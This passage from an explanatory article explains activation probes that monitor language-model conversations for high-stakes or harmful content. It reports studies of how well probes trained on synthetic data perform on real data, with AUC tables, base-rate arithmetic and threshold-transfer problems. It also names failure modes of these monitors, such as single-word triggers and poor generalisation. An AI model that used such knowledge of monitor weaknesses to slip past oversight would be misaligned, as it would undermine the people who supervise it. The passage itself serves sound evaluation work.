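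The galaxy study's 87.3%, for example, comes from epoch 197, when performance on real galaxies peaked. Training lasted at most 200 epochs and was stable by then, so the choice of epoch probably made little difference. But the study also compared three types of network and 12 distance measures, and it describes no way of choosing among them without labels for the real galaxies.

### Reading a language model's activations

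A language model computes a vector of numbers, its *activations*, at every layer for each piece of text it processes. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these activations without changing the language model. The activations thus serve as a representation, and the probe is a new head. Developers use probes to monitor conversations for things such as dangerous requests, because the language model has already computed the activations and running a probe adds almost no computation. They often train probes on conversations written by another language model, since real examples of what the probe should detect are scarce or private.

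McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. They had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low stakes, and then write messages that people might send in them. They varied the language, length and tone and removed ambiguous cases, which left about 8,000 examples. Individual words were still strong evidence of the correct label, since a classifier that only counted words was right for 88.9% of the examples.

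The probes used activations from the 31st of 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. The average AUC was 0.916 on six test sets, which included medical records, chatbot conversations and one synthetic set. The best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases when it wrongly flagged 1% of the others, compared with 55% for the best language model given the same task. Single words caused some errors. For example, a message about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery was classified as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

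Half of the examples in each test set were high-stakes, which is unlikely in real use. If the true proportion were 1%, then out of 10,000 conversations the probe would flag 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and 99 of the others. Only 30% of the conversations it flagged would be high-stakes, compared with 98% in the balanced test.

A classifier has a false-alarm rate of 1% on real data only if its threshold is set correctly for that data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold chosen on one data set doesn't carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Physicists measure scale factors because a threshold chosen on simulation can likewise give different error rates on real data.

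#### How large is the drop?

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how much performance probes lose when trained on synthetic data for three tasks: detecting high-stakes situations, detecting harmful replies, and checking whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, using either a general prompt that only defined the task or a detailed prompt that also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The table gives the average test-set AUC for probes on Gemma-3-27B, with ranges across the four writing models.

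| Training examples | High stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 590 synthetic, general prompt | 0.84–0.90 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.67–0.79 |
| 590 synthetic, detailed prompt | 0.93–0.95 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.71–0.93 |
| 30 real | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 80 real | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Largest real sample tried | 0.96 (590) | 0.95 (170) | 0.97 (300) |
| Training on the test distribution itself | 0.98 | at least 0.98 | 0.98 |

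Training on synthetic examples from the general prompt therefore lowers AUC by 0.08 to 0.14 for high-stakes situations and by 0.19 to 0.32 for instructions. Describing the real conversations to the writer of the synthetic examples removes more than half of the loss for high-stakes situations but hardly helps for harmful replies. For all three tasks, training on 80 real examples works at least as well as training on 590 synthetic ones from the general prompt.

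These losses are probably underestimates. Checkervarty used labelled conversations from the same sources as the test sets to decide when to stop training the synthetic probes, which a developer with no real labels could not do. The "real" examples are also partly artificial, because some of the wrong replies come from templates or language models.

Instruction-following is harder because its failures have less in common. A reply can refuse a harmless request, contradict a document or answer an earlier question again. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of real conversation and tested them on the others, with a typical AUC of 0.87 for high stakes but only 0.59 for instructions. Adding more examples of one kind of conversation therefore doesn't replace examples of another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that probes trained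 on short inputs fail on long ones, and that broad generalisation needs both a suitable probe design and diverse training data.

#### What a few real labels add

McKenzie and colleagues took their probes, which were trained on synthetic data, and continued training them on small numbers of labelled examples from the target data. As few as 32 examples clearly improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model. Even with 256 real examples, probes trained on both synthetic and real data did better than probes trained on the real examples alone.

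Real labels don't always give a large advantage. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared two sets of probes for detecting factual errors, one trained on seven existing benchmarks and the other on 256 labelled claims from the target task, biography writing. The benchmark probes were competitive overall, although which set did better varied between language models.

Sometimes developers cannot train on real examples. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that find names, addresses and other personal data in messages to a Japanese company's AI agents. To protect users' privacy, the probes had to be trained on synthetic messages. Probes on the raw activations lost much more performance on real messages than probes on the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a longer vector of mostly zeros. Earlier studies had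 usually found no such advantage, so it's unclear how general this result is. A small language model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the sparse autoencoder probes or better.

### What each field has to work with

| | Simulator | Real data for checking | Sample sizes | Class proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | Detailed physical model | Control regions for some classes | Up to about 100 million simulated jets and millions of real examples | Well known in control regions |
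| Galaxies | Physical model with added blur and noise | Volunteers' labels for nearby galaxies | 3,232 simulated and 6,416 real galaxies | Depend on how the survey selects galaxies |
| Vision | Game engine or rendered objects | Labelled photographs | Tens of thousands to 150,000 synthetic images | Measurable where photographs have labels |
| Language-model probes | Another language model | Small labelled sets, or none if data are private | Hundreds to thousands of synthetic conversations | Balanced in tests, usually unknown in use |

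The transport map for a 128-number representation used about 8 million jets from each simulation. The studies in other fields had far less data, and the activations of a large language model have thousands of dimensions. Pretrained networks and a few hundred real labels are more realistic in those settings.

Language model developers also have no equivalent of control regions. A physicist can select top jets without using the tagger, but there is no simple way to select a representative sample of high-stakes conversations. If 1% of conversations are high-stakes, a developer has to label about 10,000 random ones to find 100. Even with those 100, a measured detection rate of 50% would have a statistical error of 5 percentage points.
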